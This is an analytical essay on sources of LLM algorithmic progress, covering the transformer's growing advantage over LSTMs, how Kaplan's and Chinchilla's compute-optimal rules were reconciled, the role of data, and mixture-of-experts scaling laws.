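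Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the team took estimates from other papers: about 2 for mixture-of-experts, up to 1.68 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to 3 for better data. Even if all of these multiply with the 7.9, the total is only about 80. Ho and colleagues' estimate is more than 250 times larger.

### The gap between LSTMs and transformers at several scales

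A gain that grows with compute could explain that gap, so the team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. At each level of compute, they took the best loss any model had reached. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The fitted exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, imply that the gain grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, or by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in C.

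Most other changes showed no such growth. The lines for the modern and retro transformers were almost parallel, and so were those for the Adam and SGD optimisers. Gundlach and colleagues tested the four components of the retro transformer together, so opposite trends in two of them could have cancelled out, but the simpler explanation is that none of their gains depends much on scale.

They found one other scale-dependent change, the move to compute-optimal training, and calculated its gain without running experiments. They assumed the Chinchilla law is correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 rule of Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which puts less of a growing budget into data than Chinchilla does. The two rules nearly agree in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge above it.

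### What the gains add up to at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the compute they give for a notable 2023 model. The table shows the results from the first and current versions of their paper. The ICML 2026 abstract still has the total from the first version.

| Change | Gain, current version | Share of log gain | Gain, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
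| LSTM to transformer (sized by Kaplan's rule) | 352 | 72% | 725 |
| Kaplan's rule to compute-optimal training | 3.7 | 16% | 3.7 |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller components | about 2.6 | 12% | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% | 6,930 |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. This gap could come from better data, innovations the team did not test, or an error in either estimate.

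The 88% share includes all the gains from advances that depend on scale, even the part already present in the smallest models. At a loss of 5.3, the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer was worth a factor of about 6 (7.9 divided by 1.33). Growth with compute accounts for the remaining factor of about 60 in the 352. Roughly a fifth of the total log gain came from an advantage that the transformer already had in tiny models, and about two-thirds came from gains that appeared only as compute grew.

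A budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP is also far below the frontier of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues matched budgets to years using the trend for notable models in general, whose compute grew about 4.1-fold a year. At the growth rate used earlier for frontier runs, the largest run of 2023 would have used around 2×10^25 FLOP, about 1,500 times as much. The fitted lines would make the transformer's advantage about eight times larger at that scale, but this extrapolates them by another three orders of magnitude.

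### A growth rate that depends on the reference

If most of the gain comes from one old change that keeps getting more valuable, the measured rate of progress depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share the same design but are trained with more compute each year. The models' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because rising compute widens the gap. Compared with dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero.

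Nobody in this example discovers anything after the first year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies the same point to the history of AI. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. An analyst who assumes that gains are the same at every scale could record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even if researchers had changed nothing since 2018.

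Forethought separates the two effects by holding compute fixed. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, the efficiency gain over an LSTM is 21,400-fold, a doubling about every 7 months. For someone limited to 10^18 FLOP throughout, the gain is 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. Even this slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer. The 2.6-fold gain from scale-invariant changes alone would have doubled efficiency roughly once every six years.

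These figures are based on the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, and the smaller transformer gain in the current version would lower both. The first version also gives a much lower gain for 10^18 FLOP, only 20. That is hard to reconcile with its own scaling runs, where the transformer alone gave a gain of 26 at a smaller scale, so Forethought's number is more credible.

The comparison at fixed compute is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens without more hardware. It suggests that past progress would have been about half as fast if training runs had not grown. But this result is specific to 10^18 FLOP, and the switch to transformers would have brought a larger gain at a larger fixed budget.

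### How far can the extrapolation be trusted?

Anson Ho, first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, finds the idea of scale-dependence persuasive but the evidence thin. In an essay for Epoch AI, he objects that Gundlach's team trained LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and drew conclusions about 10^23, an extrapolation he calls heroic. Gains that grow with compute in small models might stop growing in large ones. Checking the 352-fold gain directly would require training an LSTM with at least 10^22 FLOP, which few people would pay for.

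The answer is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain grows about 25-fold over five orders of magnitude of LSTM compute. If a better LSTM had an exponent of 0.080, halving the gap, the gain would grow about 5-fold. That would reduce the 352 to about 70 and the total from 3,360 to about 700.

Such estimates are unstable. When the team extended the LSTM runs from 11.2 million parameters in the paper's first version to 20.5 million in the current one, the extrapolated gain from the transformer fell by half. The division of credit among the advances is much more stable. Even with a transformer gain of 70, the transformer and compute-optimal training would make up about 85% of the log total.

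An LSTM exponent of 0.080 is plausible, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and put little effort into scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues gave both the same amount of learning-rate tuning. They used a one-layer LSTM, which beat a two-layer one at both the smallest and the largest size, and removed dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, because it hurt the LSTM in their setting. They left out improved LSTMs that came after the transformer, and acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings at every scale might shrink the gap or change its slope.

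Other evidence is mixed. In the first version, the team reported a transformer exponent of 0.094, which is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that an independent study found with the same tokeniser. There is no such check for the LSTM on text, although a 2021 study of speech models also found steeper scaling for transformers. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2022 in which exponents changed little across architectures.

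They also compare their results with earlier estimates of the transformer's gain, but the comparison supports their results less than it seems to. Their fit puts the gain at about 77 for 2017 compute levels, which they describe as slightly above a figure of 60 from Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues quoted that figure from an older study, which compared the transformer with a 2014 translation model. Ho and colleagues' own estimate was 7.2, and even the top of its interval is well below 77. The other estimate in the comparison, a range of 20 to 50 from *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, depends on comparisons with wasteful ensembles.

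The transformer's line is therefore probably steeper, and a gain in the hundreds at 10^22 FLOP is plausible. I would not rely on the second digit of any of these numbers, and even the first could be wrong.

### Was the total ever 22,000?

The number that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain may be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues assumed all laboratories had equally good methods in a given year. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Ho and colleagues may therefore have attributed to data some gains that came from better methods, or the reverse.

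If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to data and understates progress. It overstates progress if good methods allow laboratories to use less data. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes. With a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was -0.5.

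To guess which case applies, Whitfill compared the exponent for data from controlled experiments, about 0.37, with the one from Ho and colleagues' fit, about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly term divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

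Taken literally, dividing the exponential rate by nine would reduce a 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold, which is less than Gundlach and colleagues measured in their smallest models.

But much of the difference between the exponents probably has a simpler cause. Ho and colleagues generally fitted total loss with no irreducible term, whereas the experiments fitted only the part of the loss that more data can remove. If that part is a tenth of the total, an exponent of 0.37 on the part looks like 0.037 on the whole. The yearly term shrinks in the same proportion, so its ratio to the exponent need not change. This fits Ho and colleagues' report that adding an irreducible term made little difference to their doubling times. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

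Selection bias is still a good reason to distrust the precise total. Using updated data, Ho now estimates a threefold gain a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 64, so wide that it is consistent with almost any account of where progress came from.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, since both lower the loss of a model of a given size. The researcher Beren Millidge argues in "Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress" that most of the gains came from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages but now filter text heavily, pay experts to write it, and generate it with other models. In Ho's account of the argument, laboratories would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars on data if it did not help.

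Some gains from data are very large. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so this kind of imitation makes progress look faster than it is. The distortion is probably smaller at the frontier, where there may be no larger model to imitate.

Patel and Han tested the effect of data directly. They combined seven published model designs, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), with seven public text collections from the same period, and trained the combinations with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

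At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the gain. The two gains again did not multiply. The estimate for both together is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while 12.0 times 3.7 is 44. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, but they mean that the effects on benchmark scores roughly add, which doesn't imply that the savings in compute multiply.

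This conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' findings less than it first appears to. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach's team found to be the most important change. Both teams agree that later adjustments to the transformer saved little compute in small models. They disagree mainly about the gains from data, which Gundlach and colleagues put at a factor of 3 at most, and much of that disagreement is about what to measure. Text chosen for its educational value may make a model much better at answering exam questions but only slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text.

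One of Patel and Han's results shows how much the choice of test matters. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than older web text. Patel and Han suggest that most of its contents were of little use for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile could easily have beaten the web text on a test of programming or law.

Nanochat, a small open model released seven years after GPT-2, provides a rough check. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a possible breakdown of this 600-fold saving: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, but removing the hardware factor leaves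 a 100-fold saving, equivalent to efficiency doubling about every 13 months. That gain came at a low and nearly constant level of capability, without any help from the switch to transformers. Progress at fixed compute looks much faster when it is measured by benchmarks and includes improvements in data.

It is uncertain whether the same holds at the frontier, because Patel and Han warn that clean data may matter less in large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that the benefit of filtering falls as compute rises, until it is best not to filter at all. Filtering would then be a scale-dependent advance that looks attractive in a small experiment but is useless in a large run. Ho, however, notes that capabilities kept improving during a year in which training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, but gains that depend on growing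 compute cannot.

Both data and advances whose gains grow with compute probably contributed to past progress. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with compute, is the best available explanation for most of the improvement in loss since the LSTM. Data is the better supported explanation for the improvement in benchmark scores since GPT-2, at least in small models.

### A gain that grows is not a gain that hides

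Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to hinder discovery because scale-dependent advances may look modest in small experiments. Their own results make the transformer a poor example of this. Even at the easier loss target, the transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9, or 5.9 by the less favourable method. No other change they tested in small models reached a factor of 2, so a researcher who ranked these ideas by their results in the smallest models would have put the transformer first.

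The experiments also took very little compute. Training a transformer with 29 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter, as in the first version of the paper, takes about 2×10^17 FLOP, or less than four minutes on an H100 at its rated speed. The gain grew from 7.9 to 29 within runs of this kind, so a researcher could have seen that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. If the fitted lines are extended to smaller scales, the LSTM would match the transformer only at about 1/1,600 of the compute it needed for the easier target, which is far too little for a useful experiment.

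A small experiment would have shown which method was better, but not how large the gain would eventually become, which matters for deciding how much to invest. Compute-optimal training would have been harder to discover at small scale, because the new rule was barely more efficient than the old one at the scale where Kaplan's team ran its experiments.

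## Could compute-optimal training have been worked out on small models?

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text, because doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. The compute-optimal model is large enough to make full use of its training text, but small enough to be trained on as much text as its size requires.

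Developers can't find the compute-optimal model size by trial and error at the frontier, because each trial would take as much compute as the final run. Instead, they find the best size at several small budgets and extrapolate. They usually assume that the best number of parameters N grows with compute C as a power law, N ∝ C^a, so the best number of training tokens grows as C^(1-a). When they extrapolate to a much larger budget, a small error in a produces a large error in the predicted model size.

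### Two rules and where they lead

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), estimated a, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, at 0.73. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), estimated a at about 0.5, which means that model size and training data should grow at the same rate.

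Suppose both teams had agreed that the best model for 1.2×10^20 FLOP has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens. The table shows how it would scale up under each team's exponents.

| Compute | Exponent | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times more | 0.73 | 29 billion | 69 billion | 2.4 |
| 100 times more | 0.5 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 |
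| 10,000 times more | 0.73 | 830 billion | 240 billion | 0.3 |
| 10,000 times more | 0.5 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 |

Developers mostly followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly less. All three trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

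### How Hoffmann's team found the newer rule

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave 0.50.
- They fixed nine budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. Loss plotted against size forms a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. This gave 0.49.
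- They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the runs, where D is the number of tokens, and calculated the best size from it. This gave 0.46.

The last method needs only a short calculation. Since C is about 6ND, loss at a fixed budget is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting for D makes N^(α+β) proportional to C^β, so the optimal N grows as C^a, with a = β/(α+β). If extra parameters and extra data reduce loss at similar rates, α and β are about equal and a is about 0.5.

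For Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, these methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was about 190 times smaller, so this was an extrapolation. The team tested it by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on the same budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It also did better on 58 of 62 tasks in another collection, BIG-bench. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also took much less compute to run.

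Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of text, so some of its advantage over Gopher may have come from those changes. A smaller test isolated the effect of model size better. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the new rule gave 2.86 billion. Hoffmann's team trained a model close to each size, with the same depth-to-width ratio, and the smaller one performed better. Each run used less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute, so once someone had proposed a rival rule, a test far below frontier scale was enough to choose between the two.

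### What went wrong in 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model and measured loss partway through. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Hoffmann's team showed that a mismatched schedule raises loss, but not that it changes the exponent.

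*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman et al., 2024) reproduced Kaplan's 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time. It used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, with budgets from about 10^16 to 2.6×10^19 FLOP. It started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's team had lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size.

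| Cumulative correction | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Growth in model size for 100 times more compute (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 2020 setup) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 47-fold |
| Count the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 26-fold |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 16-fold |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 14-fold |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 10-fold |

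The final layer turns a model's internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out when they counted parameters and compute. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest models Porian's team trained, the final layer accounts for about 90% of the total.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's team gave every model a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was longer than the best training run for their compute budget. These models needed extra text to get through the warmup, so they seemed to need more data than they did. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because it left the best small models with only a few hundred training steps.

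Matching the decay changed the exponent by only 0.03, though Hoffmann's team had thought this correction essential. The final setup used no decay, yet its extrapolation to Chinchilla's budget came within 15% of Chinchilla's size. *Agentic Large Language Models* still repeated a version of the schedule explanation in October 2026.

The three important errors all became less severe as models grew. An error like this changes the slope of the fitted line, whereas an error of the same percentage at every size only shifts the line. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the difference by deliberately corrupting Chinchilla's parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made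 the ratio vary with compute.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much of the same diagnosis using only published numbers. They used the formula fitted to Hoffmann's data to simulate training for models in Kaplan's size range, and left out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), as Kaplan's team had. The simulated exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula itself implied about 0.5.

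They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Even with four learning rates for each model, these runs took only about 1.3×10^17 FLOP, or about two minutes on an H100 at its rated speed.

DeepMind could not have worked out Chinchilla's size from such tiny runs. Other training schemes gave exponents from 0.46 to 0.58. Extrapolating to Gopher's budget spans about seven orders of magnitude, so an error of 0.04 in the exponent changes the recommended size by a factor of two. But the runs were enough to show that the 2020 exponent depended on how one counted parameters.

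Kaplan's team left out the embeddings because models of different depths fell on a single line without them, but this choice also made the extrapolation worse.

### An error in the later study too

The 2022 study also contained a mistake. At Chinchilla's scale, its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla with 20. The two ratios differ this much even though the formula's exponent, 0.46, looks close to the other two estimates.

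In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. Their refit gave an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their own fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. The early stop also explained why their reported interval, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

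Finding this mistake did not require training a model. Three methods applied to much the same runs gave different answers, which suggested that something was wrong. Kaplan's team had no comparable set of estimates.

### Were small experiments at fault, or careless ones?

On one reading, small experiments misled the field for two years. Kaplan's team were skilled researchers and their trends looked straight over many orders of magnitude, yet their advice wasted compute in some of the most expensive training runs of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues also found a slight curve in their own data, so fits to their smallest runs gave different predictions from fits to their largest. They took this as a reason to include bigger models.

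The other reading is that the experiments were flawed, and better ones of the same size would have been enough. Porian's results are strong evidence for this. The final experiment on one dataset, including the search for good settings, took about 3.6×10^20 FLOP, which is roughly 1/900 of GPT-3's training compute, or about four days on one H100 at its rated speed. A leading laboratory could easily have run it in 2020.

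Porian's team already knew the answer they were looking for. They tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's ratio, though they argue that this made little difference. Without knowing the answer, a researcher in 2020 might have corrected the layer count, found an exponent of 0.70 and stopped there.

Still, each correction could be justified without knowing the answer. The final layer does use compute, and a warmup should not last longer than the training run. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser also lowered the loss of small models substantially, by up to 0.5 each, and a careful researcher would want those gains regardless of their effect on the exponent.

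The second reading is therefore closer to the truth, although "careless" is a little harsh, because Kaplan's team noticed the batch-size problem and tried to correct for it. They missed two other problems that are much easier to see in retrospect.

It is less clear that anyone would have looked for the errors without large models, because the wrong rule does little harm at small scale. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, the larger model in the test at 10^21 FLOP would have had a loss only about 0.4% higher, equivalent to wasting a tenth of its compute. The same formula implies that Gopher's training wasted about half of its compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a larger gain, 3.7-fold, at an intermediate budget, so the size of the waste depends on the assumptions. Even after Chinchilla exposed the conflict, nobody published a full explanation for two more years.

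In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws contradicted each other at large scale. Their rule for spending compute implied that data should grow with compute as C^0.26, but their measurements of overfitting implied C^0.54. They calculated that the predictions would conflict at around 9×10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which is close to the budget that Gopher and Chinchilla later used. They conjectured that models at that scale might have learned all the reliable information in text. The contradiction was also a reason to recheck the rule for spending compute, which needed only small models.

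### The rule since 2022

A ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well for the problem Hoffmann's team set out to solve. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Chinchilla's published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this hardly affected the ratio.

The remaining disputes are mostly about how to fit the curves. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) examines the method of fitting a parabola to the loss curve, which many leading laboratories have used. The curve is not exactly a parabola, so the fitted minimum can miss the true one, especially when the experiments are poorly centred on it. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the method gave a token count about 60% too high. Using that count would have wasted only about 6.5% of the compute budget, because loss changes slowly near the optimum.

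A larger challenge comes from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*. The usual formula treats the benefits of size and data as independent, but this team at Meta found that they interact. They raised the combined size and data terms to a fitted power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

They fitted both formulas to a set of runs totaling 6.5×10^20 FLOP, which varied model size only in short training runs and the amount of data only on small models. On three test runs of about 10^22 FLOP each, the new formula's predictions of loss were off by 1.2% on average and the old one's by 14.6%. At frontier scale, the two formulas can imply ratios of tokens to parameters that differ 100-fold. Small experiments can therefore be very informative, but only with the right formula, and a good fit does not guarantee that the formula is right. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) extrapolated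 four published sets of runs to 300 times their largest compute. Equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

Many developers no longer want the compute-optimal size. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on far more text takes more compute to reach the same loss but less to run. Czech and colleagues report that developers now usually overtrain small and medium models in this way but often still train their largest models close to the optimum.

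The case for overtraining is stronger if a model can try a problem many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fixes the compute available for both training and answering. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to generate a token, so ten attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as one by a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, and finds that the best models under these conditions are much smaller and trained on much more text than Chinchilla's rule implies.

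They based this on 106 models with at most 901 million parameters, many of them from Porian's study, and confirmed it by training new overtrained models. Their forecasts for 10^25 FLOP are still extrapolations. The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on being able to recognise the right answer.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the rule further because they have two sizes: the total number of parameters and the smaller number active for each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that, at all five compute budgets tested, the best total size rises and the best active size falls as a model uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that the best split of compute between experts and attention changed with the budget. A developer of such a model therefore has to fit a new rule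 instead of reusing 20 tokens per parameter.

A poor choice of training length can also make another advance look worse than it is. In a 2022 study, Aidan Clark and colleagues found that adding experts helped less as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that Clark's team had trained every model on the same number of tokens, and so may have underestimated the benefit.

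## Did mixture-of-experts models show their value at small scale?

Clark found that experts help less as models grow, which would mean that small experiments overstate the value of mixture-of-experts. Later studies found that the benefit grows with scale. Both conclusions came from runs far below the frontier, so the dispute is a good test of whether small runs can reveal how a gain changes with scale as well as the gain itself.

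### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately and holds most of the block's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of the feed-forward layers with sets of alternative ones, the experts, each with its own parameters. A small component called the router multiplies a token's internal representation x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, and turns the scores into probabilities p_i(x). Only the few experts with the highest probabilities process the token. The layer's output is the sum, over those experts, of

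p_i(x)·E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Because the probabilities multiply the outputs, ordinary training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model.

Suppose a block represents each token with 1,000 numbers. In a common design, its attention layer has about 4 million parameters and its feed-forward layer about 8 million. If 64 experts of the same size replace the feed-forward layer and a router sends each token to one of them, the block has about 516 million parameters, 43 times as many as before. Each token still passes through only 12 million of these, called the active parameters. The router adds another 64,000 parameters, which increases the arithmetic by about half a percent.

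### The first experiments

Mixtures of experts date from the early 1990s, but Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) were the first to show a large benefit from running only a few experts at a time, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They placed a layer of experts between two LSTM layers and trained a series of models on news sentences, varying the number of experts while keeping the computation per word almost constant. Each word went to four experts, so the model with only four was in effect dense.

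| Experts | Parameters, excluding the input and output layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 million | 45.0 |
| 32 | 38 million | 39.7 |
| 256 | 273 million | 35.7 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 34.6 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 34.1 |

The largest model trained for 15 hours on 16 Nvidia K40 chips. At the speed the team measured, that is about 6×10^17 FLOP, equivalent to 11 minutes on an H100 at its rated speed. The best published LSTM had used about 12 times as much compute for the same number of passes through the data, and its perplexity was slightly worse, at 34.7. Even the 32-expert model was clearly better than the dense ones, so it took little compute to discover the idea and see its value.

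In a second experiment, the team trained similar models on a larger collection of news, and experts helped more when training lasted longer. After 10 billion words, the best mixture-of-experts model had a perplexity 30% lower than a dense model with about the same arithmetic per word. After 100 billion words, the difference was 39%.

These were LSTMs, and the transformer soon replaced them. The mixture-of-experts translation model that the first transformers beat came from this same 2017 paper. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) put experts into transformers and simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. Its models reached the same quality as T5, Google's family of dense transformers, up to seven times faster with the same arithmetic per token. Models with as few as two experts showed some benefit.

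One of their main comparisons used only 32 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. The mixture-of-experts model reached the target loss in 63 hours, which is at most about 4×10^20 FLOP at the chips' rated speed. T5-Large, a dense model that does more arithmetic per token, took 131 hours. In the same test, the mixture-of-experts model processed 1,000 examples a second, compared with 1,600 for a dense model with the same arithmetic per token, a slowdown that FLOP counts don't measure.

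### Does the benefit shrink as models grow?

The speedup over the largest T5 model was four times instead of seven. The comparisons differed in more than size, but other researchers soon reported a similar pattern. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) found that mixture-of-experts models needed about a quarter of the compute to match dense models at modest budgets, and that this advantage narrowed at scale. Their largest model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, still consistently beat a dense model that used the same compute.

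Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, turned the pattern into a formula. They trained 168 models with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters, up to 512 experts and three methods of routing. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

where N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts. The effect of adding experts is the slope b + c·log N. Since b is negative and c is positive, the slope gets closer to zero as N grows. With the best routing method, ten times as many experts lowered the loss by about 8% in the smallest models but only about 4% in the largest. The slope reaches zero at log N = -b/c, which the team put at 937 billion active parameters for the best method and about 85 billion for the other two. Beyond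 that size, experts would not help at all.

Clark's team warned that these cutoffs were sensitive to small changes in b. A change of 0.01 would have moved one of the 85-billion cutoffs to 9 billion. A model they trained with that routing method and 7 billion active parameters still beat its dense equivalent by a wide margin. They had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and they expected the cutoffs to rise with longer training.

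That choice tied model size to training length. The smallest models trained on about 8,700 tokens per active parameter and the largest on 100. A model at the 937-billion cutoff would train on 0.14, far too few even for a dense model. Experts make a shortage of text worse, since each of 64 experts receives on average only a sixty-fourth of the tokens. An appendix to the same paper has some direct evidence for this. Training four times longer lowered the loss of a 15-million-parameter dense model by 0.05, and that of a version with 512 experts by 0.07.

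*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares six of these laws, and Clark's is the only one without a term for the amount of training data.

### Varying training length and expert size

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, changed two settings that earlier studies had kept fixed. They trained for between 16 and 130 billion tokens, and they varied the size of the experts, which Clark's team had made as large as the feed-forward layer they replaced. Splitting each of 64 experts into eight gives 512 small ones. A token then uses eight instead of one, so the active parameters stay the same but the router has many more combinations available. From more than 100 runs, the team fitted

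L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula with an extra term for G, the number of pieces per original expert. N is the total number of parameters, active or not, and the constants are newly fitted.

The formula predicts that, with the best settings for each budget, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Past 10^25 FLOP, the predicted gain is more than 40-fold. The largest mixture-of-experts run behind the formula used at most about 7×10^19 FLOP, so the second figure is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. The formula also implies that the gain grows by only about 15% for every tenfold increase in compute, so a small experiment would have shown most of the eventual benefit.

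Krajewski and colleagues mainly blame the fixed training length for Clark's result, but their formula only partly supports this. With full-sized experts and the best training length for each budget, their published coefficients give a gain of about 11 at 2×10^20 FLOP and about 15 at 5×10^25, so the benefit does not shrink once training length can vary. But fixing training at 130 billion tokens does not reproduce Clark's cutoff. At a trillion active parameters, the formula still predicts a lower loss with full-sized experts (about 1.7) than for a dense model (2.0). The fixed training length probably explains some of the shrinking benefit, and the rest may come from the imprecise cutoffs or other differences between the two sets of experiments.

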